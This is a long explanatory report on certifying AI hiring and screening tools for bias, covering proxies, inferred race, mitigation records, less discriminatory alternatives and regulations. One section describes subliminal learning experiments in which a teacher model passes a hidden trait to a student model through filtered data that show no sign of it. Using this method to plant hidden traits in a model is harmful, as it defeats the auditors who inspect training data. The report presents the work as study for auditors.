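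Meanwhile, the model became better at predicting its training text because that text was its own increasingly predictable writing. A developer might mistake this for progress, but the model's results on a general knowledge test fell sharply in later rounds. The first round is more worrying, because bias rose by this measure while general knowledge hardly changed. Proskurina and colleagues used only one very small model, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial models.

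A reviewer who compared the synthetic biographies with real ones might notice stereotypes becoming more common. But some traits can pass between models through data that show no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the original experiment:

1. The researchers told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls.
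2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait.
3. They trained a copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining sequences.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal. It chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary sentences. They instructed a teacher model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A separate model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students whose teacher had no favourite animal. The effect was almost as strong, at 18 points, when the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested.

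Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that training on filtered text could strengthen a model's stereotypes about race, gender, religion and class, even though the text did not mention the groups concerned.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's parameters. It occurred only with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training a small add-on, and it usually depended on keeping the same instructions the model had in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions, but in only 13% with none. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that traits also transferred with full retraining, and in additional model families, when researchers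 altered the teacher model's internal calculations instead of just giving it instructions. Most early attempts to transfer traits between different kinds of models failed, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work that succeeded using ordinary language instead of numbers. The effect is probably real but hard to predict.

A certifier therefore can't rule out hidden bias in a model by inspecting the content of the synthetic data it was trained on. The experiments don't show that ordinary training data are full of hidden prejudice, because the researchers gave the teacher model its trait on purpose, and most of the traits were a preference for some animal. Nobody has measured how often social bias passes between models this way by accident. The experiments also concern text written by models, so they give no reason to suspect a tool that learned only from human-written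 applications and managers' ratings.

If a language model wrote or summarised any of the training data, the vendor should record which model it was and test that model for bias, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. The vendor should also test the finished tool. Methods for inspecting training data may improve. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that some synthetic data pushed the student model's parameters in a direction that matched the researchers' alteration of the teacher model. However, the researchers already knew which direction to look for, which an auditor usually would not.

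### Datasets too large to read

A reviewer can read a few thousand employee records, but not all the web pages in a language model's training set. The reviewer can read a random sample instead, but if 3,000 documents contain nothing demeaning, a collection of a billion could still contain about a million demeaning documents, by the same formula as for matched prompts.

Software can count words across a whole collection of text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) counts mentions of gender, religion and other traits in the training text of small language models. Men appeared more often than women in every collection, and the resulting models also leaned towards men. The match suggests a link, but counts don't show how the text described anyone.

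Developers also use automatic filters to remove toxic text before training, and these can introduce bias. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people as cisgender (not transgender). Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender mentions, so the direction of the bias depends on the filter.

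Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure may not apply to the whole web, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. Still, a developer who reports filtering out toxic text has not shown that the remaining text is fairer, because the filters may have removed harmless writing about the groups they were supposed to protect.

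### Data that the buyer cannot see

Most buyers can't carry out even these limited checks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclosed about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The index also changed its criteria and added companies, which explains part of the fall, but most of the companies scored in both years did worse.

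Even a model that anyone can download may have secret training data. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released their main models openly, averaged only 30 for transparency. IBM scored 95, which suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Buyers therefore can't rule out that a model was trained on questions from a benchmark such as BBQ.

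If a screening tool runs on a commercial language model, the tool's vendor probably can't review that model's training data. The certificate should include this limitation, and the vendor will have to rely on tests of the finished system. But the vendor can review any hiring records it used to adapt the model. It can trace where they came from, count them, check the ratings, and look for columns that might reveal an applicant's group, such as postcode.

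## Checking correlations and proxies

A column such as postcode may be a proxy, meaning a feature or combination of features that carries information about a protected trait. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose AI system learns from past loans that people in one postcode often default. The bank's data do not include skin colour, but if most people in that postcode share an ethnic origin, the system will treat that group worse.

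Deleting the protected trait does not make a model fair. The pymetrics models scored people on how they played games and still showed adverse impact by race. If a developer deletes the sex column from the UCI Adult income data, another column still contains the values "husband" and "wife".

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proves that deleting the trait from a lender's data can even leave both groups and the lender worse off. Suppose a lender needs at least 60% of its borrowers to repay. Among people with long credit histories, 80% of group A and 20% of group B repay. Among people with short histories, the figures are reversed. A lender who knows each person's group can lend profitably to people in group A with long histories and people in group B with short ones. If the groups are the same size and the lender doesn't know who belongs to which, everyone appears to have a 50% chance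 of repaying, and nobody gets a loan.

An auditor can look for proxies with three checks:

1. Compare each input feature with the protected trait.
2. Train a second model to predict the trait from all the features together.
3. Compare the tool's output with the trait, both with and without controls for legitimate differences between the groups.

### Checking one feature at a time

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), tells developers to consider whether any feature is a proxy and suggests a "proxy analysis" to find out. In its example, a model learns that creditworthy people capitalise words correctly in loan applications, which could penalise people with dyslexia.

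The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, reports in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders often sort features into green, yellow and red lists, but that regulators have not told them where to set the boundaries between them.

A feature and a trait can have zero correlation and still be dependent, meaning that knowing one tells you something about the other. Suppose applicants ask for morning, afternoon or night shifts, coded 1, 2 and 3, and a third of applicants choose each. Everyone in group B asks for afternoons, and everyone in group A asks for mornings or nights. The average code is 2 in both groups, so the correlation is zero, but you can tell every applicant's group from the shift they asked for.

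Sharma simulated a less extreme case, in which one part of a feature's range contained mostly members of a group that made up 20% of the population. In the most revealing tenth of the range, 91% of people belonged to the group, but the correlation was only 0.02. Sharma therefore proposes dividing each feature into regions and flagging it if the group's share of any region reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

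Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times as common the region must be inside the group as outside it. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would make proxies for small groups very hard to find. For the 3% group, a region would have to be about 614 times as common inside the group as outside it.

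The test looks for the most extreme region, so it will sometimes flag a harmless feature by chance. Sharma recommends confidence intervals and a correction for multiple tests. Choosing B also requires judgement. Sharma suggests using features that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, as reference points, but this risks excusing a proxy because lenders are used to it.

### Features that reveal a group only in combination

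Now suppose an application form has two yes-or-no questions, and applicants answer each as if by flipping a coin. An applicant belongs to group B if the two answers differ and to group A if they match. Among 1,000 applicants, the typical numbers are:

| First answer | Second answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 250 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 250 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 250 |
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 0 |

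For each question, 500 people answer "yes" and 500 answer "no", and each set of 500 includes 250 people from each group. Each answer is therefore independent of the group, so its correlation with the group is zero and Sharma's test would miss it too. But the two answers together determine the group, and a tool that rejects everyone whose answers differ would reject all of group B.

Real features seldom combine this neatly. More often, many weak clues add up. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history revealing their gender. The second check is designed to find such combinations. The auditor trains a model to predict the trait from all the features, then measures its AUC on people who were not in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

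The second model should be at least as flexible as the tool. In the coin-flip example, a model that only adds up weighted answers would have an AUC of 0.5 whatever the weights, while a small decision tree would have an AUC of 1. So a low AUC does not prove that the features contain no information about the trait, because a better model might find some.

### Race in X-rays

The best-known example of a hidden proxy comes from medical imaging. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The models' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

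The researchers could not find the feature that made race predictable, so a developer who wanted to remove this proxy would not know what to delete. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

Not every kind of scan gives this result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and did not work well at other institutions. The models seemed to rely on other patient characteristics that differed between racial groups.

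### Whether a model uses the information

Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to recognise race, but a model trained to diagnose disease might contain information about race without using it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that race, sex and age were easy to predict from the internal calculations of diagnostic models (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024). The models from which these traits were easiest to predict also tended to have the largest gaps in error rates between groups, and the correlations the researchers highlighted ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. This suggests that the models used the information, but something else about their training could have both made the traits easier to predict and widened the gaps.

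Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether models use the patient characteristics they encode. They took the internal numbers that models produced for 230,697 X-rays, subtracted the part that varied linearly with race, and retrained the final diagnostic step. Race had been fairly easy to predict, with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing this signal lowered the AUC for diagnosis by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.77), but removing its signal lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much.

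The result covers only the simplest way of using race. After the subtraction, a more flexible model could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91. In a limited test with a nonlinear removal method, race again mattered much less than heart failure, though its effect was not quite zero.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether removing signals for traits such as age makes diagnosis fairer. Kim and colleagues removed the signals for age and two heart conditions, and the gaps between age groups did not narrow. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports that removing the linear signals for sex, race and age narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the model called sick patients healthy.

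The results may differ because Kim and colleagues compared AUCs, which describe how well a model ranks patients, while Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in AUC for any model at either. At a threshold shared by all patients, however, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease. The lack of significant differences in AUC does not prove that the models ranked patients equally well in every group, but an auditor who checked only the AUC would have missed large differences in error rates.

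Software that looks for this kind of reliance on protected traits can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* combines 13 detection methods, and three of them reported a problem in every test on data that contained none. Successfully predicting the trait or getting an alarm from such software is a good reason to investigate, but the auditor still has to measure the tool's decisions at the pass mark the employer will use.

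### When a correlation reflects a relevant difference

The third check compares the tool's output with the trait. When decisions are yes-or-no and there are two groups, zero correlation does imply independence, because it means the groups' selection rates are equal. A gap in selection rates is harder to interpret, since it may reflect a difference between the groups that matters for the job.

Suppose 300 of 500 applicants from group A have a forklift licence, compared with 200 of 500 from group B. A tool selects half of the licence holders and nobody else:

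| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Licence holders selected | 150 of 300 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Others selected | 0 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| All applicants selected | 30% | 20% |

The raw gap is ten points. It disappears if the auditor controls for the licence, which means comparing only people with the same licence status. These numbers would be the same whether the job was driving forklifts or answering phones. The licence is a good explanation of the gap for the forklift job, but if the job is answering phones, the licence requirement is itself the problem, and controlling for it hides a real disparity.

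The US Supreme Court dealt with a requirement of this kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, and the court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) quotes the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who pointed out that controlling for diplomas would probably have made the racial disparity look smaller. The paper also gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

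A control can also create a false disparity. Suppose 200 of 500 applicants in each group would do the job well, and a perfect tool selects exactly those people. Former managers gave good references to all 200 in group A but to only 150 of the 200 in group B, and to none of the unsuitable applicants. An auditor who controls for references gets this result:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, with a good reference | 200 of 200 | 150 of 150 |
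| Selected, without one | 0 of 300 | 50 of 350 (14%) |
| All applicants selected | 40% | 40% |

Among people without a good reference, the tool appears to favour group B. In fact it has only corrected the managers' prejudice.

Leaving out a control can be just as misleading. In the data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, all the Hispanic test patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients came from the other. A comparison that pooled the hospitals would partly have measured differences between hospitals, so the researchers tested each hospital separately.

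### Choosing the controls

An auditor needs a causal argument for each control, because statistics alone cannot determine which controls to use. The argument should cover why the control matters for the job and whether discrimination could have affected it. A licence that the law requires for the work is easy to defend as a control, but a manager's rating is much harder to defend because prejudice may have influenced it.

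Jung and colleagues offer a method for cases in which the purpose of a decision is clear and someone has recorded the results. They studied 2.2 million occasions between 2008 and 2011 on which New York police stopped a pedestrian, and asked whether officers frisked people of different races equally often. A frisk is meant to find weapons. Their method has three steps:

1. Use all the recorded information, including race, to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon.
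2. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated chance.
3. Calculate how much the answer could change if officers had seen something important that they did not record.

With no controls, the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. When the researchers controlled for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, the figure fell to about 1.2. When they controlled only for the chance of carrying a weapon, it rose to about 2. The long list of controls had hidden much of the disparity because it included factors like "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which poorly predicted a weapon. A disparity remained even when the researchers assumed that an unrecorded factor could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

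This method is hard to use in hiring because employers don't know how rejected applicants would have performed, and prejudice may distort the ratings of the people they hired.

The screening tool's vendor made a claim about the raw difference in selection rates, so testing that claim requires no controls. If the tool fails the test, the vendor could argue that a relevant difference explains the gap, but that would be a different claim. Anyone who certifies an adjusted gap should choose the controls before seeing the results, give the reason for each, and also publish the raw gap.

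### When nobody recorded the trait

All three checks require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Asking people is the best method, but many decline to answer, as most pymetrics applicants did about race. Even a few missing answers can matter. Suppose 100 of the screening tool's 1,000 applicants do not state their group. The tool selected 29 of them, and its selection rates among the other 900 are still 30% for group A and 28% for group B. If all 29 belong to group A and the 71 it rejected belong to group B, the true gap across all 1,000 applicants is about 10 points in favour of group A. If the reverse is true, the gap is about 6 points in favour of group B. These extremes are unlikely, but the auditor can't rule out a smaller distortion.

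The law sometimes restricts collecting or using the data these checks need. US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race for a credit card or car loan, although they must for a mortgage (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). There is an exception for voluntary answers that a lender uses only to check its own compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). In the UK, the ICO warns that organisations may need extra safeguards if they use protected characteristics to test for fairness.

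Auditors who lack data on race often infer it from names and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are in group A and 40% in group B, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 group A members and four in 10,000 group B members. BISG multiplies the two figures for each group, giving 0.6 × 1 for group A and 0.4 × 4 for group B, so the chance that the applicant is in group B is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%.

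The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is often false because relatives live near one another. It also needs detailed statistics on names and places, so researchers mostly use it in the United States, according to *ℓBISG* (2026). It does not estimate whether a person has a disability.

Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that also uses first names, using data on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. By their figures, it correctly classified 81% of all voters but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters as white. Such errors depend on where people live. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white. This pattern makes the errors more serious than random ones, which would only make a disparity look smaller.

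Chen and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. An auditor who assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood will conclude that the lender approved all of group A and none of group B.

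The auditor can instead count each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. This gives the right answer for the first lender. But suppose a second lender discriminates between neighbours, approving 80% of group A and 70% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the poor one:

| | True gap | Everyone assigned to the likelier group | Everyone counted by probability |
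|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Second lender | 30 points | 54 points | About 22 points |

Counting by probability underestimates the second lender's gap because it treats neighbours as interchangeable, and so misses discrimination between them. Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone in about 17 million real mortgage applications. They found that assigning people to groups generally exaggerated the disparities, while counting by probability understated them. The amount of exaggeration depended on how certain they required each assignment to be.

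Xin and colleagues compared car insurance prices for voters in North Carolina. Black voters' average premium was $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the researchers used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when they used inferred race. The error from inferring race would probably be smaller for real customers, because the researchers gave each voter the average price for their postcode, age and sex, so the prices and the inferred race both depended heavily on address.

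A larger sample does not fix these errors. A signer who has only inferred data should compare the inferences with self-reported answers from as many of the same applicants as possible. Xin and colleagues also cite methods that calculate the range of disparities compatible with the data, instead of a single estimate. The vendor could certify its five-point tolerance from inferred data only if that whole range, widened to allow for sampling error, were within five points of zero.

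## Documenting mitigation, and what laws and buyers accept

Mitigation means any step to reduce bias in a model's data, training, outputs or use. The screening tool's vendor could start with the 20-point gap for phone jobs. If retraining shrinks the gap, a buyer will want to know what the vendor changed, what the change made worse and which disparities remain, and can learn this only from a written record. Laws on AI bias also mostly concern records and measurements, and none of those discussed below requires a model to be free of bias in general.

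### What a useful record contains

A good record lets someone who distrusts the vendor check its reasoning. It lists the harms the vendor considered, the measures and tolerances it chose in advance, the tests it ran, the steps it took, the results before and after, the options it rejected, the disparities that remain and the people who signed. An invented entry for the phone jobs might look like this:

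| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm considered | Suitable applicants from group B lose interviews for phone jobs |
| Measure and tolerance | Gap between the groups in the share of applicants who reach the pass mark, less than 5 points in either direction. Vendor and employer agreed this on 6 July 2026, before anyone ran version 3.2 |
| Result for version 3.1 | On 400 new applications from each group, 40% of group A and 21% of group B reached the pass mark. The 90% interval for the gap is 13.8 to 24.2 points. Verdict: fail |
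| Suspected cause | The tool favours unbroken work histories, which are less common in group B |
| Step taken | The vendor removed career breaks from the inputs and retrained the model |
| Result for version 3.2 | On the same applications, 33% and 29%. The interval is −1.4 to 9.4 points. Verdict: insufficient information |
| Cost | Among past employees, the AUC for predicting a good rating fell from 0.71 to 0.70 |
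| Options rejected | A lower pass mark for group B, because applicants with equal scores would get different results. A lower pass mark for everyone, because the gap was still 15 points |
| Remaining disparities | The phone gap may still exceed the tolerance. Messaging jobs had a 16-point gap in favour of group B in version 3.1, and the vendor has not yet worked on it. Nobody has tested what recruiters do with version 3.2 |
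| Signed | The vendor's head of data science and the employer's head of recruitment, 18 September 2026 |

The entry records both the verdict and the fact that retraining cut the gap from 19 points to 4. A less careful vendor would have left out the verdict. The entry supports a claim that the vendor found a problem and reduced it, but doesn't yet support a certificate. The vendor ran both versions on the same applications, so a change in who applied cannot explain the improvement. If it had tried 20 fixes on those 800 applications and reported only the best one, luck could explain part of the improvement, so the record should also include failed attempts.

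### Datasheets, model cards, IEEE 7003 and assurance cases

Datasheets and model cards are two standard formats for such records. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018. It accompanies a dataset and gives the reason for collecting the data, the people they describe, the labelling method and the uses to avoid. A buyer would learn from the screening tool's datasheet that the labels are managers' ratings. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card soon afterwards. It is a short report on a trained model's intended uses, known limits and performance for each group. A model card for the screening tool could show that it rejects 55% of suitable applicants from group B. However, a developer can complete both documents without stating a tolerance or drawing a conclusion, and neither covers what recruiters do.

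IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for addressing algorithmic bias. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", a running record of whom the system might affect, which biases matter and what they decided to do about them. Conformity is useful evidence that a developer has considered bias systematically, but the standard does not set a maximum disparity, so the developer could still sell a tool with a 20-point gap between groups.

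An assurance case is an argument in writing, a method that comes from safety engineering. Its author puts a claim at the top, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The vendor's claim about a five-point tolerance would need at least these:

- The applicants in the test resemble the people who will apply.
- The records of applicants' groups are accurate enough.
- The 90% interval lies inside the tolerance.
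- The employer uses the version that the vendor tested.
- Recruiters do not widen the gap.

An assurance case makes missing evidence easy to see, and here the vendor has none for the last claim. The format fits a certificate best because it shows such gaps and, unlike the other formats, connects the evidence to a conclusion. But whoever writes the case chooses the smaller claims and usually wants the top one to be true. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the work on the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people doing it assumed the aircraft was safe. An assurance case for a hiring tool therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to look for flaws in it.

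### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The row for rejected options can matter in court. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains the three stages of a disparate-impact case in the United States. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact. The defendant then argues that the practice serves a legitimate business need. Finally, the plaintiff can reply that another practice, called a less discriminatory alternative, would serve that need equally well with a smaller disparity.

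Alternative AI models are often easy to produce. A developer who trains the same kind of model 100 times, with small random changes, will usually get 100 models that are about equally accurate but select different people. Some will have smaller gaps between groups than others. Consumer and civil rights organisations have therefore urged companies to search for the fairer models before release, and by early 2025 several federal and state regulators had told companies to do so. A signer faces several obstacles to finishing that search and certifying that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

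Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, there is always a decision rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and shows no disparity on another. The rule memorises which people in the first dataset turned out well and selects them. In the second dataset, it selects everyone, or the same share of each group. A plaintiff could present this rule as more accurate and less discriminatory than the employer's tool, although it would be useless for judging new applicants.

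Developers normally catch rules that merely fit old data by testing them on data held back during training, but in a lawsuit both sides have usually seen all the data. New applicants would not solve the problem quickly, because an employer learns how well people perform only after a delay, and only for those it hires. Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative. Under their definition, a model qualifies only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Two models of the same type are fairly easy to compare on a representative dataset. But if the employer uses a simple formula and the plaintiff offers a complicated neural network, the court has to judge whether the network merely fits the old data.

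Which model looks fairer can also change after release. Suppose two models look equally fair beforehand and the employer picks one at random. A year later, the applicants' data show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think the pre-release data are better for deciding whether the employer did something wrong, because that is all it could have known, while the later data are better for deciding what it should use from now on. They leave it to the courts to balance these aims.

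#### Whether base rates make a disparity unavoidable

A company might reply that the groups have different base rates, so any accurate tool must select them at different rates. This is true of a perfect tool, but seldom of a real one. Laufer and colleagues measure a tool's usefulness, U, as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, with a weight λ on the false positives. An equally useful alternative with no gap in selection rates exists whenever the tool's usefulness is no higher than

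U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' base rates. Group 1 has the higher base rate.

In the earlier example, groups C and D have 1,000 people each and base rates of 50% and 20%. The tool selected 560 of the 700 suitable people and 140 of the 1,300 unsuitable ones, so with λ = 1 its usefulness is 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69. It selected 50% of group C and 20% of group D, and the formula gives a limit of 1 − (1,000/1,300) × 0.3 = 0.77. The tool is below the limit, so a better rule exists. This rule selects all 700 suitable people, plus 300 unsuitable people from group D. That makes 500 people from each group and a usefulness of 0.77, which equals the limit.

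The result is less helpful than it sounds. To follow the rule in the example, an employer would have to know in advance who is suitable. The rule also has a false positive rate of zero in group C and 37.5% in group D, so it is less discriminatory only when measured by selection rates. Laufer and colleagues say the result does not mean that less discriminatory models are always available or easy to find. But the result does refute the general argument that differing base rates rule out any improvement.

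#### Whether a company can search every alternative

Even a company with complete information about its applicants may be unable to find the best alternative. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any fairer and equally useful rule exists is NP-complete, which means no known method can solve every case quickly. They show that choosing which kinds of applicant to select so that two groups' rates match exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total.

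The computation is hard only if a company must find the rule with exactly the smallest possible disparity. With the same complete information, it can efficiently find a rule that comes very close. If the law ignores trivial improvements, as Laufer and colleagues recommend, a company can't use that difficulty as an excuse for not searching. Real companies have samples instead of complete information, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they can find a near-optimal rule efficiently, though researchers have developed practical search methods for some kinds of model.

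Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search on the UCI Adult income data. They took 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of people, and tested it on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100, over 2,000 repetitions:

| Type of model and search | Change in the selection gap | Change in usefulness | How often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the new people |
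|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of traits), resampled data | −1.7 points | −1.9 points | 64% |
| Random forest (many trees that vote), resampled data | −1.0 point | +1.2 points | 37% |
| Random forest, new random starting point | −0.6 points | +1.3 points | 30% |

The search narrowed the gap in every case, and it did so without making the random forests less useful. On a smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, it made no significant difference. These gains are modest, but the method is crude and never tries to reduce the disparity during training, so a more serious search might do better.

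The last column matters most for record-keeping. With random forests, an honest search usually rejected a model that proved fairer on new people. Some scholars have suggested penalising companies that considered a less discriminatory model and rejected it. Laufer and colleagues advise against this, and they are right, because penalties would also discourage companies from recording what they had tried.

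*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test for alternatives, which it defines as models that are at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The null hypothesis is that no alternative exists, so a significant result is evidence that the company could have done better. As with other significance tests, an insignificant result doesn't prove the null hypothesis, so it can't certify that the tool is the fairest available.

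A signer could write that the vendor trained 100 alternatives by a stated method and chose the one with the smallest gap among those that were at least as accurate. Evidence can support that claim, but not "no less discriminatory alternative exists", which a signer should not write.

### What the rules ask for

Some rules on biased AI forbid certain outcomes, some require a measurement, and some require evidence that the developer looked for bias and responded to what it found.

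| Rule | Position in late 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 | A measurement, with no pass mark |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 | Evidence of care |
| European standard prEN 18283 | Draft of November 2026 | Evidence of care |
| California's employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | No unlawful discrimination, with testing as evidence of care |
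| US federal employment law | Statute in force, but agencies are retreating from enforcement | No unjustified disparate impact |
| US federal purchasing principles | In force for language models that agencies buy | Political neutrality, which vendors must measure and disclose |

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out the minimum an audit must calculate. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores,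 the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

The law sets no pass mark. DCWP states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

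The calculation can also miss a disparity. If half of each group scores above the median but the employer interviews only the top tenth, all of whom belong to group A, the published ratio would still be 1. Auditors may combine data from several employers and types of job, which can hide disparities in particular positions. They may also leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. They are not allowed to infer anyone's race or sex. If there are too few real applicants, they can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

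#### The European Union

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act sets no limit on how large a disparity may be.

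These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A system put on the market before its date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor selling a screening tool in Europe today therefore can't truthfully say that the law required the tool to meet Article 10, and a buyer who wants those checks now has to ask for them in the contract.

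The same regulation makes testing easier. It adds Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as race or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Orrick reports that the permission now extends beyond those providers. Anyone who relies on it must first consider using less sensitive or synthetic data, and must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it in good time. The change removes one excuse for not testing by race, but it does not itself create a duty to test.

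Companies will be able to use official European standards to show that they comply, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. Its summary in *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, covers bias in data and bias from the algorithm's design. It includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under that wording, the companies that make and use a system have a large say in which biases count, while applicants have no say.

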